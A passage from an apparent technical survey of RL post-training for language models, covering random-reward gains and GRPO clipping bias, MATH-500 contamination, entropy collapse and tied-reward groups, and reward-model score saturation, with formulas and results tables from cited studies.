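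Let $\mu$ be the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, which is about 0.48 for groups of 16. The average push on a token with probability ratio $\rho$ is then

$$\mu\,\nabla\rho \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The reward is still pure noise, but the expected update is no longer zero.

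A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper clipping limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never removes an update that would raise the token's probability, and can only help that probability recover after a large fall. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping limits how much unlikely tokens can gain in probability but does not limit likely ones.

The argument has a gap. Clipping also protects the rare token from falling below 0.016, so what the formula describes is a pull toward the policy that wrote the batch. It becomes a pull toward likely tokens only if the upper limit does more work than the lower one. (Later experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that it does.)

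Shao and colleagues tested the idea by switching clipping off in three ways. Two of them made a single update per batch, and accuracy stayed roughly flat, but those runs also made only an eighth as many updates in total. The third is the cleanest comparison because it removed clipping from the code and kept the number of updates the same. Its results were the least clear, since the runs were erratic and some reached high accuracy.

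### Memorised test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that some models had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. On a newer set of problems from May 2025, neither model did so for any problem. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen saw many of the MATH-500 problems during its original training.

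To create a test that no model could have seen, researchers generated arithmetic expressions at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps. The model improved steadily when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined the model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised solutions. The audit is strong evidence that the model memorised solutions, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this explains the gain. The experiment changed the training problems as well as the test, and the new problems need long decimal answers that the model almost never gets exactly right. A model that gains from random rewards only on tasks it already does well would also fail to improve in this experiment, whether or not it had memorised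 answers.

They also found that the chat template, the fixed text that wraps a question for a conversational model, considerably lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training was a return to the score the model already had without the template. Prompts have large effects on this model in general. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its starting score.

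### Algorithms that stay flat

In a 2025 online note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards. RLOO is REINFORCE with a baseline that leaves out the answer being scored. REBEL fits the change in log-probability between two answers to the difference in their rewards. Neither uses clipping, and accuracy stayed flat with both. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

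A rise on one seed and a fall on another doesn't by itself prove a bias, because a large random walk with no preferred direction would look the same. The pattern does show that GRPO amplified the noise more than RLOO did, which could come from clipping, dividing by the standard deviation, or larger effective steps.

The second experiment is better evidence that training pushes the policy in a particular direction. It used a bandit with two arms that were equally good on average, so there was nothing to learn. GRPO drifted toward whichever arm the policy was more likely to choose at the start, but REINFORCE did not. The experiment involved no language, memorised answers or code, so the drift must come from the algorithm.

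The language-model runs by Oertell's team are hard to compare with those of Shao and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's team used one-fifth the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The smaller learning rate alone would make a random walk look flatter.

### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the original experiment with nearly the same settings and got a different result. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and runs often improved without it, while some that used it got worse. With stricter clipping limits of 0.1 and 0.15, some runs again failed, and the successful ones all ended near 70 percent on MATH-500. The two teams also disagree about the original prompt. Chen and colleagues write that it lacked the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues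 describe using Qwen's official prompt, which contains that instruction.

The experiment shows that a gain doesn't require clipping. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that clipping is too weak to matter as a learning signal, because by their calculation the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison ignores whether each part keeps pushing in the same direction. The unclipped part is noise, so its accumulated effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. A steady bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would catch up after about $17^2$, or 289, updates, and the run by Shao and colleagues made about 2,400.

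Their own explanation is that strong models benefit. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. A real checker would give those answers a total reward, measured from the group mean, of $n(G-n)/G$. Chen and colleagues define damage as the part of this total that is lost when a coin replaces the checker, and show that the expected damage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The paper argues that a stronger model is therefore damaged less and is more likely to improve.

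For every value of $n$, the expected damage equals the entire advantage the checker would have given correct answers, so the coin gives them no advantage on average. A strong model loses less only because it had less left to learn from that prompt, and a weak model with two correct answers out of sixteen also loses just 1.75. The formula can explain why training curves are smoother for strong models, but not why they rise.

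The pattern is still worth taking seriously. When the models were trained on hard AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger reasoning models made early gains. These were QwQ-32B, from the developers of Qwen, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model.

Random rewards can improve a model that isn't Qwen, but the gain may not last. Trained without clipping, the distilled Llama went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

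Chen and colleagues take the Llama gains as evidence against the contamination account. But they write in one place that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, and in another that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama family. If the first statement is right, the Llama gains can't rule out contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B provides better evidence. It may also have seen the test problems but didn't make similar gains, so memorised problems are evidently not enough to produce them.

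### What clipping does to entropy

The papers' results are much more consistent on entropy than on accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that its entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

The rise needs explaining first, since noise might seem just as likely to sharpen a policy as to flatten it. Take a policy with only two possible answers, one of which has probability $\beta$. Chen and colleagues show that, for a small step size $\eta$ and no clipping, the expected change in entropy is approximately

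$$-c\,\eta^2 \left(1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the group size. The bracket is positive when $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824. Noise therefore lowers expected entropy if the likelier answer has a probability below about 0.82, and raises it if that answer is already more likely than that.

For example, suppose noise moves the gap between the two logits up or down by 1, with equal chances. If the likelier answer starts at 0.6, it ends at 0.80 or 0.36, and average entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.57. If it starts at 0.95, it ends at 0.98 or 0.87, and average entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Entropy rises in the second case because the policy is already nearly certain, so a step toward certainty removes less entropy than a step away from it adds.

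Language models are usually in the nearly certain range. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions to estimate a general version of the bracketed expression. The estimate was negative for 358 of the questions, which is consistent with entropy rising when training doesn't use clipping.

Park and colleagues proved that clipping's upper limit lowers entropy, relative to an unclipped update, by deleting some positive updates. They also proved that the lower limit raises entropy by deleting some negative updates.

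The proof depends on one token holding nearly all the probability at each position. That token's probability can't rise by 20 percent, and under the conditions of the proof it doesn't fall far enough to reach the lower limit. Clipping therefore affects only the unlikely tokens. It makes the policy more certain when it removes updates that would raise their probabilities, and preserves some variety when it removes updates that would push them toward zero.

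The condition is realistic for much of the text a model generates. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct worked on grade-school maths problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. Park and colleagues also trained a model with random initial parameters, whose next-token probabilities are nearly uniform. Its entropy barely changed, even with much tighter clipping limits. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

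When both clipping limits are set at 0.2, the upper limit lowers entropy more than the lower limit raises it, so entropy falls. In one test, Park and colleagues copied a model after its first update on a batch and changed only the clipping rule for the second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005. This test used real rewards, but entropy also fell with equal limits under random rewards. This may be partly because the upper limit is closer in log-probability, 0.18 above the starting point compared with 0.22 below it for the lower limit, so noise of equal size in both directions reaches the upper limit first.

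This supplies the step missing from Shao and colleagues' argument, that clipping makes likely tokens more likely on balance. Clipping can also matter even when it is rare. In Chen and colleagues' runs, a rule that affected about one token in a thousand was enough to reverse the direction in which entropy changed.

It doesn't settle what causes the gains in accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy is the main effect of random-reward training and may account for the improved reasoning. But entropy fell in their Llama and OLMo runs as well, and those are the families that mostly failed to improve for Shao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve while entropy rose. Falling entropy is thus neither sufficient for a gain nor necessary for one. (With real rewards, the reward itself also affects entropy.)

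### Where the results conflict

| Study | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen-Math gains 21 points, Llama and OLMo mostly flat or worse | Flat, or erratic with some large gains |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen-Math gains on MATH-500 but not reliably on new arithmetic | – |
| Oertell and colleagues | GRPO goes up on one seed and down on another | Flat with RLOO and REBEL |
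| Chen and colleagues | Some runs gain and others decline, entropy falls | Runs often gain, one breaks down, entropy rises |
| Park and colleagues | Entropy falls in Qwen, Llama and OLMo | Entropy rises when only the upper limit is off |

Shao and Chen used the same model, training problems and learning rate but drew opposite conclusions about clipping. Their unclipped runs differ less than those conclusions suggest, since both teams saw large swings and some high scores. The average of a random walk means little without many seeds, so a handful of runs per setting can easily support either conclusion.

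The other disagreements arise partly because the studies address different questions. The audit by Wu and colleagues identifies something Qwen had stored, and the bandit shows the direction of GRPO's bias, but neither measures how much of the 21 points its finding accounts for. All three accounts could be partly right, since a model could have memorised solutions, many of them written in code, and clipping could then make those solutions more frequent.

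### Tests from 2026

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they give the clipping bias as the explanation and say the gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The difference between model families has persisted with a newer generation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved when training rewarded incorrect labels, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not. The paper attributes the gains to shortcuts through memorised answers, although the signs of this were weaker in Qwen3-8B. These results are only indirect evidence about coin-flip rewards, because a reward for matching a particular wrong label does distinguish between answers and can favour sound reasoning that goes wrong at the last step.

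*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested random rewards on narrow and broad sets of prompts. On a narrow set of maths prompts, random rewards reproduced the gains on Qwen. On a broad set, the entropy of OLMo models rose and they lost some of what they had learned before. The paper concludes that narrow prompts make a model more likely to repeat answers it already tended to give, which helps if those answers are mostly right and hurts otherwise. The difference in prompts may also explain the apparent conflict with Park and colleagues, who saw entropy fall in OLMo but used only grade-school maths problems for their random-reward runs.

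*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has the most informative design. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different points in the model's original training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The small sets of added parameters that training adjusted also started out identical. One checkpoint still gained more on average, and its results varied more.

Accounts based on the quality of the sampled answers, including the one from Chen and colleagues, can't easily explain this result, because both checkpoints were trained on the same answers. The difference must lie in how each model responds to an update. OLMo can also improve with random rewards, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

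A second experiment in the same paper replaced the problems with random tokens. When the whole prompt was random and nothing indicated a task, the model improved little. Random rewards seem to strengthen the relevant behaviour only if some cue brings it out first.

### What noise can leave behind

When a coin flip decides each reward, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so anything the trained model can do must come from its original parameters, the prompts and luck.

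Accuracy can still rise substantially. Suppose clipping gradually moves the three-answer policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Accuracy rises from 60 to 98 percent if A is the correct answer, but falls from 10 to 1 percent if C is correct. In both cases, the algorithm makes the same updates and the average reward stays at one half throughout training. The model appears to have learned mathematics only if its most probable answer was already correct.

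Without clipping, training on random rewards has less of a preferred direction, so the policy mostly drifts. Some runs will drift toward better scores. If the experimenter runs six seeds and keeps the checkpoint with the best test score, that choice brings in information about the task, because it uses the test as a reward even though the training algorithm never saw it.

Drift can also do harm, and how much depends on what the trainer samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, random rewards damaged abilities in the domains that the training prompts covered and left other domains largely intact. The explosion in the distilled Llama run was a different failure, in which the updates became too large for training to remain stable. The reward did not selectively penalize good answers in either case.

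## Entropy collapse as cause and consequence

Rewards that separate good answers from bad ones can also narrow the range of answers a policy gives. If the range narrows far enough, the answers in a group become nearly identical and earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Entropy collapse would then cause tied rewards, which would keep the policy collapsed.

### Collapse or convergence

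Entropy should fall during successful training, because a model that has learned to solve a problem should stop trying methods that fail. Entropy collapse happens when entropy falls too soon, while the reward could still rise.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer research questions with up to 75 rounds of web searches and other tool use. Their software declared a collapse when entropy had dropped sharply and the reward had stayed flat for several checks in a row. But a model that has reached its limit also shows low entropy and a flat reward. To tell the two apart, someone has to reach a higher reward another way, such as by restarting training from an earlier copy of the model.

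Entropy can also fall without any loss of variety among the good answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole answers by correctness:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho\, H_+ + (1-\rho)\, H_-$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy, $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome (at most 0.69), and $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the entropies among correct and wrong answers. If $H_+$ is 20 and $H_-$ is 60, raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent cuts the total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. The example is plausible, since wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones in their runs.

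Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and narrowed the gap between them. They also trained the model with many variants of GRPO. The table shows final entropy per token and average percentage scores on five maths tests. The untrained model scored 20.4 for accuracy and 68.4 for pass@64.

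| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

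Final entropy varies sixtyfold across the runs, while accuracy stays within about three points. Low entropy mainly reduces pass@64, which is lowest in the two runs whose entropy ended below 0.02. Low entropy alone is therefore poor evidence that training has failed.

The opposite failure is entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the learning signal. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mild form of it in Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DAPO. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and erratic after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. Answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise.

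### What one update does to entropy

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which answers it favours. Differentiating the entropy formula through the softmax shows that a small change $\Delta z_k$ in the logit of answer $k$ changes entropy by about $-\pi(k)\,(\log \pi(k) + H)\,\Delta z_k$. Since $H$ is minus the average log-probability, the bracket measures how far answer $k$'s log-probability lies above the average. Adding up the contributions of all the answers gives a covariance:

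$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_k \pi(k)\,\big(\log \pi(k) + H\big)\,\Delta z_k = -\,\text{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\log \pi,\; \Delta z\big)$$

An update lowers entropy if it mostly raises the logits of likely answers and increases entropy if it mostly raises the logits of unlikely ones.

The remaining step is to put in the logit changes that training makes. Natural policy gradient changes each logit, on average, by the learning rate times the answer's advantage, so

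$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\text{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\log \pi,\; A\big)$$

This is the best-known form of a result from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit change by the answer's probability, which replaces $A$ with $\pi A$ inside the covariance. Wu and colleagues use this second form.

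Training can raise or lower the entropy of the three-answer policy, which has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of one average update of ordinary policy gradient with a step size of 1 and advantages measured relative to the policy's average reward.

| Correct answer | Advantages of A, B and C | Change from the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the most likely | +0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.081 | −0.095 |
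| C, the least likely | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | +0.024 | +0.024 |

Entropy usually falls because a reasonably good model's likely answers tend to be correct. Training on problems where the model is confidently wrong should raise entropy, at least until the correct answer becomes the most likely one.

### How well the covariance predicts real training

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the covariance estimate with measured entropy changes during GRPO training of three models. The correlation was close to zero for all three, between −0.00006 and 0.05. Rank correlations, which measure only whether larger predictions go with larger changes, were between 0.04 and 0.08.

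They blame an assumption that every prompt in a batch has the same entropy. A token with a probability of 0.3 has a log-probability of −1.2. If the next-token entropy is 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.5, so the token is less likely than average and rewarding it raises entropy. If the entropy is 2, the average is −2, so the same token is more likely than average and rewarding it lowers entropy. A covariance over the whole batch uses one average for both cases, so it can get the sign of the entropy change wrong.

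Hao and colleagues' own estimate, which uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping, reached rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. The poor predictions are therefore evidence against pooling tokens from different contexts, but not against the derivation for a single distribution. Even the better estimate treats each logit as separately adjustable, although a real model's logits share parameters.

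### Why the losses add up

A formula for one step doesn't explain why entropy should keep falling for hundreds of steps. Two accounts from 2026 address this.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated effect of every token on entropy in each update. During the first 50 steps, the total decrease was much larger than the total increase, and the measured entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. It fell almost as fast with a single update per batch, when clipping has no effect, so real rewards can cause a collapse without clipping. This account does little to explain the imbalance, but the likely reason is again that training mostly rewards tokens the model already favoured.

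Huang and colleagues explain the fall in entropy without assuming a preference for likely answers. They prove that updates that average to zero still lower expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. In the earlier calculation, one step of either uniform praise or uniform punishment lowered the average entropy of the three-answer policy. Their proof extends this result to repeated updates.

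One set of runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave every answer a reward of +1, and another gave every answer −1, both with no baseline. Entropy trended downward over the long run in both sets. In the −1 runs, it rose at most steps, but the occasional falls were large enough to outweigh the rises.

The proof applies only where the concavity condition holds. With two possible answers, the condition fails once the likelier one passes a probability of about 0.82, the point at which Chen and colleagues found that noise starts to raise entropy. The proof therefore better explains how a varied policy starts to narrow than how a nearly certain one becomes more certain. It also doesn't apply to tied groups in GRPO, which add no noise.

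### From low entropy to tied groups

The proposed loop runs as follows:

1. The policy narrows, so the answers in a group become alike.
2. Answers that are alike earn equal rewards.
3. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero.
4. The reward supplies no gradient that could restore variety, and the next group is just as narrow.

Verma's (2026) guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that seems to have gone through this. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, its answers converged, and learning stalled. Verma concludes that entropy collapse and vanishing advantages "are the same failure", measured in two ways.

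The third step follows from arithmetic, but the others depend on the circumstances. A tie also removes the gradient that had been lowering entropy on that prompt, so the loop can keep a policy narrow but can't narrow it further. Any further fall in entropy must have another source.

### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, make the most detailed case for the whole loop. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before reinforcement learning, trains a model to imitate example answers. Practitioners commonly start GRPO from the SFT checkpoint with the best accuracy. Aphale and Liu suspected that long SFT could raise accuracy while reducing the variety in the model's answers that GRPO needs.

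Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was fine-tuned on 5,000 programming problems, with checkpoints saved after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. Each checkpoint then went through the same 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight, no KL penalty and a reward only for programs that passed every test. The table shows pass@1 before GRPO and the highest pass@10 during GRPO, both in percent, on a fixed set of 40 problems, averaged over three seeds.

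| Passes of SFT | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

The checkpoint that looked best before GRPO performed worst during it. A separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem gave less favorable results for every checkpoint. Pass@10 ended lower than it started for all of them, falling 7 points after one pass of SFT and 15 points after 5.8 passes.

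In the one run with detailed figures, the 5.8-pass model's accuracy fell to 8.5 percent by step 50 and to 2.0 percent by step 200. At 2.0 percent, the tie formula implies that 85 percent of groups have no reward gradient. Aphale and Liu describe the policy at that point as effectively frozen. Their evidence for each link in the chain is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Longer SFT lowers entropy | Measurement, but from the prompt alone, without generating answers |
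| Low entropy makes the answers alike | None directly |
| The answers earn equal rewards | Calculation from test accuracy |
| Equal rewards remove the gradient | GRPO's formula, with no measurement of gradient size |
| The policy then deteriorates further | Measurement of the decline, but no test of its cause |

The missing link is a problem because the accuracy figures suggest that the answers were not all alike. At step 200, the model got 16 of the 800 test answers right (2.0 percent), and its pass@10 was 17.6 percent. Both figures are possible only if the 16 correct answers were spread over about a dozen of the 40 problems. A model that kept repeating itself would have a pass@10 close to its pass@1. The model's answers to the same problem still varied in whether they passed the programming tests, although almost all of them failed.

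The timing also fits the loop poorly. Before GRPO, pass@10 was about 70 percent, so only about 30 percent of groups of ten would have failed completely on these test problems. At step 50, accuracy had already fallen by more than half, but about half of such groups would still have contained a success. The decline began while many groups still provided a training signal, so ties look more like a consequence of the decline than its first cause. The policy also kept changing, since pass@10 recovered to 33 percent by step 400.

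Low entropy seems to have been harmless where success was common enough. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, longer SFT cut entropy by more than half, from 0.399 to 0.185, yet GRPO reached a peak pass@10 of 86 to 89 percent from every checkpoint. The model's starting accuracy was at least 35 percent, far above the 8.3 percent at which half of all groups of eight have tied rewards.

The other experiment restored entropy in the overtrained Qwen model with label smoothing, which teaches a model to keep a little probability on every token. Accuracy before GRPO rose to 60 percent, the highest in the study, but pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, the formula gives ties in under 2 percent of groups, so ties can't have started this failure. Aphale and Liu attribute it to the added randomness going to arbitrary tokens instead of plausible alternatives.

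The study is good evidence that too much imitation can make a model a worse starting point for GRPO, but much weaker evidence that tied groups were the cause. Entropy partly predicted the outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the fifteen Qwen runs.

### Ties without collapse, and collapse without ties

Verma's claim holds when the entropy of whole answers is very low. The formula from Huang and colleagues shows that this entropy can't be smaller than the entropy of being right or wrong. If whole-answer entropy is below 0.2, accuracy on that prompt must be below about 5 percent or above about 95 percent, and at least two-thirds of groups of eight answers will tie.

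Training logs usually report entropy per token, but a policy can look nearly deterministic at almost every token and still produce very different answers. For example, a 500-token answer with an average entropy of 0.018 nats per token has a total entropy of 9 nats, about the same as a choice among 8,000 equally likely answers.

Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with four updates per batch ended with an entropy of 0.018, but the trained model had an accuracy of 31 percent and a pass@64 of 63 percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. At least ten problems must therefore have received both right and wrong answers. If a 500-token answer were completely determined except for one even choice between a correct method and a wrong one, its average entropy would be 0.0014 per token, yet fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight would tie.

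Rewards can also tie when entropy is high. A model that guesses uniformly among a thousand wrong answers has an entropy of 6.9 nats, but every answer in a group gets the same reward. The overtrained model at step 200 was probably in a milder version of this state. Making such a policy more random won't help unless it gives some probability to a correct answer.

Entropy collapse and tied groups are therefore two failures that overlap. A trainer who sees both should check which came first.

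### Do the remedies restore learning?

Most remedies try to prevent collapse, so they provide little evidence about reviving a policy that has already collapsed.

Asymmetric clipping, which DAPO introduced as Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 0.2 to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability. It reliably keeps entropy up, but its effect on accuracy varies. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by one point and raised pass@64 by 2.5 points compared with GRPO at the same number of updates. Hao and colleagues measured an average of 44.7 on six maths tests, compared with 44.2 for plain GRPO. For Verma's search agent, it only delayed the collapse.

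The strength of an entropy bonus is hard to set. Verma found that a weak bonus let the collapse return and a strong one made the agent incoherent. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a threshold. When the threshold was the untrained model's entropy, maths accuracy kept improving and ended slightly higher than with plain GRPO, so the model evidently didn't have to give up variety to improve.

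Some methods act on particular tokens. Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, limits updates on tokens whose log-probability and advantage have a high covariance, and had the best pass@64 in the table. But blocking updates on a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave almost the same accuracy, 44.9 percent, so choosing them by covariance may matter less than the theory implies. Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, gives less weight to any token with a large estimated effect on entropy in either direction. It averaged 48.6 on the six tests, compared with 44.2 for GRPO, which suggests that steady entropy may help more than high entropy.

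Improving accuracy doesn't require raising entropy either. One method gives larger advantages to high-entropy tokens to encourage exploration. In tests by Hao's and Jin's teams, it made entropy collapse faster, because those tokens have the largest effect on entropy, whether they raise or lower it. Yet in Jin and colleagues' comparison, it reached 45.5 percent accuracy, higher than any run in the table, with a final entropy of 0.017.

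Wu and colleagues blame both entropy collapse and entropy explosion on using the group's mean reward as the baseline, and they use a quantile of the group's rewards instead. When rewards are 0 or 1, so is this baseline, and training reinforces only the successes on hard prompts and penalizes only the failures on easy ones. They report higher accuracy even though about 80 percent of answers get an advantage of zero. However, their proof that the new baseline controls entropy omits a term. A baseline doesn't change the expected update, so it can't affect the expected change in entropy to first order. Any real effect on entropy must come from sampling noise, clipping or repeated updates.

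Of these remedies, only rolling back to an earlier checkpoint starts from a diagnosed collapse. When their rule detected a collapse, Tang and colleagues restored the model and optimizer from step 20, strengthened the entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy recovered, the reward began to rise again, and by step 25 the model scored higher on validation questions than the original run had. The earlier plateau was therefore probably not the model's limit. But this was a single run with several changes at once, and because it discarded the collapsed policy, it doesn't show whether such a policy can recover its variety through further training.

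## Reward models whose scores saturate

A policy can give varied answers and still get almost no training signal if the reward model scores them all nearly alike. This is usually called saturation, a term with three meanings in RLHF. It can mean that a judge gives almost every answer the top mark, that a trainer deliberately flattens high scores by passing them through a function, or that the average reward stops rising although the answers still differ.

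A flat average reward does the least harm to the gradient. If half the rewards in a group are 0.6 and half are 1.0, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −1 and +1, no matter how long the average has stayed at 0.8. The gradient depends on the spread of the rewards around their average.

### How quickly the gradient fades

Razin and colleagues proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a multiple of the reward's standard deviation to the power two-thirds, regardless of the average reward. If the standard deviation falls eightfold, from 0.08 to 0.01, the bound falls fourfold, since $8^{2/3} = 4$. The gradient itself can fall faster than the bound, because it is proportional to the differences between rewards. If a reward model keeps its ranking but compresses every difference eightfold, the gradient also shrinks eightfold.

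The same bound holds for PPO at the first step on each batch. At later steps, the bound has an extra term that grows with the distance the policy has moved since sampling. Optimizers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards have a small spread still contributes little compared with the others.

The experiments supporting the theorem used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are old, small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, reinforcement learning mostly changed rewards on prompts where the initial spread in reward was large. The correlation between initial spread and change in reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 under imitation training. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average reward of 0.10, while imitation training followed by reinforcement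 learning reached 0.54. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses didn't help.

Too little sampling could have produced the same pattern. Razin and colleagues therefore built small classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Training on inputs whose rewards had a small spread still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, so better sampling would not have been enough.

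### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. A reward model that scores three answers 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 can be perfectly accurate and still produce a very small gradient.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to this case. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If Var is 64 times smaller, this minimum time is four times as long.

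They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using a strong existing reward model as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. Five reward models trained on its labels ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, but their scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth kept the ground truth's ranking exactly but compressed the differences between scores, for a variance of 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with the other five. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of those five even worked better than training directly on the ground truth, whose variance was 0.26.

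Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on a standard dataset and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. There were only a handful of reward models, and one was built to be accurate but low-variance, so the negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general rule. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

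More recent studies use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks in each answer. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but its scores were nearly constant within each of eight groups of answers saved late in training. Scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied more, and training with them produced the best policy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, report that a conventional reward model scored 86 percent on the benchmark RewardBench2, compared with 49 percent for their own method, yet produced a policy 9.5 points worse. The methods differ in much more than the spread of their scores, but the result is another reason not to choose a reward model by benchmark accuracy alone.

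### A hundredth of a point, a full-sized penalty

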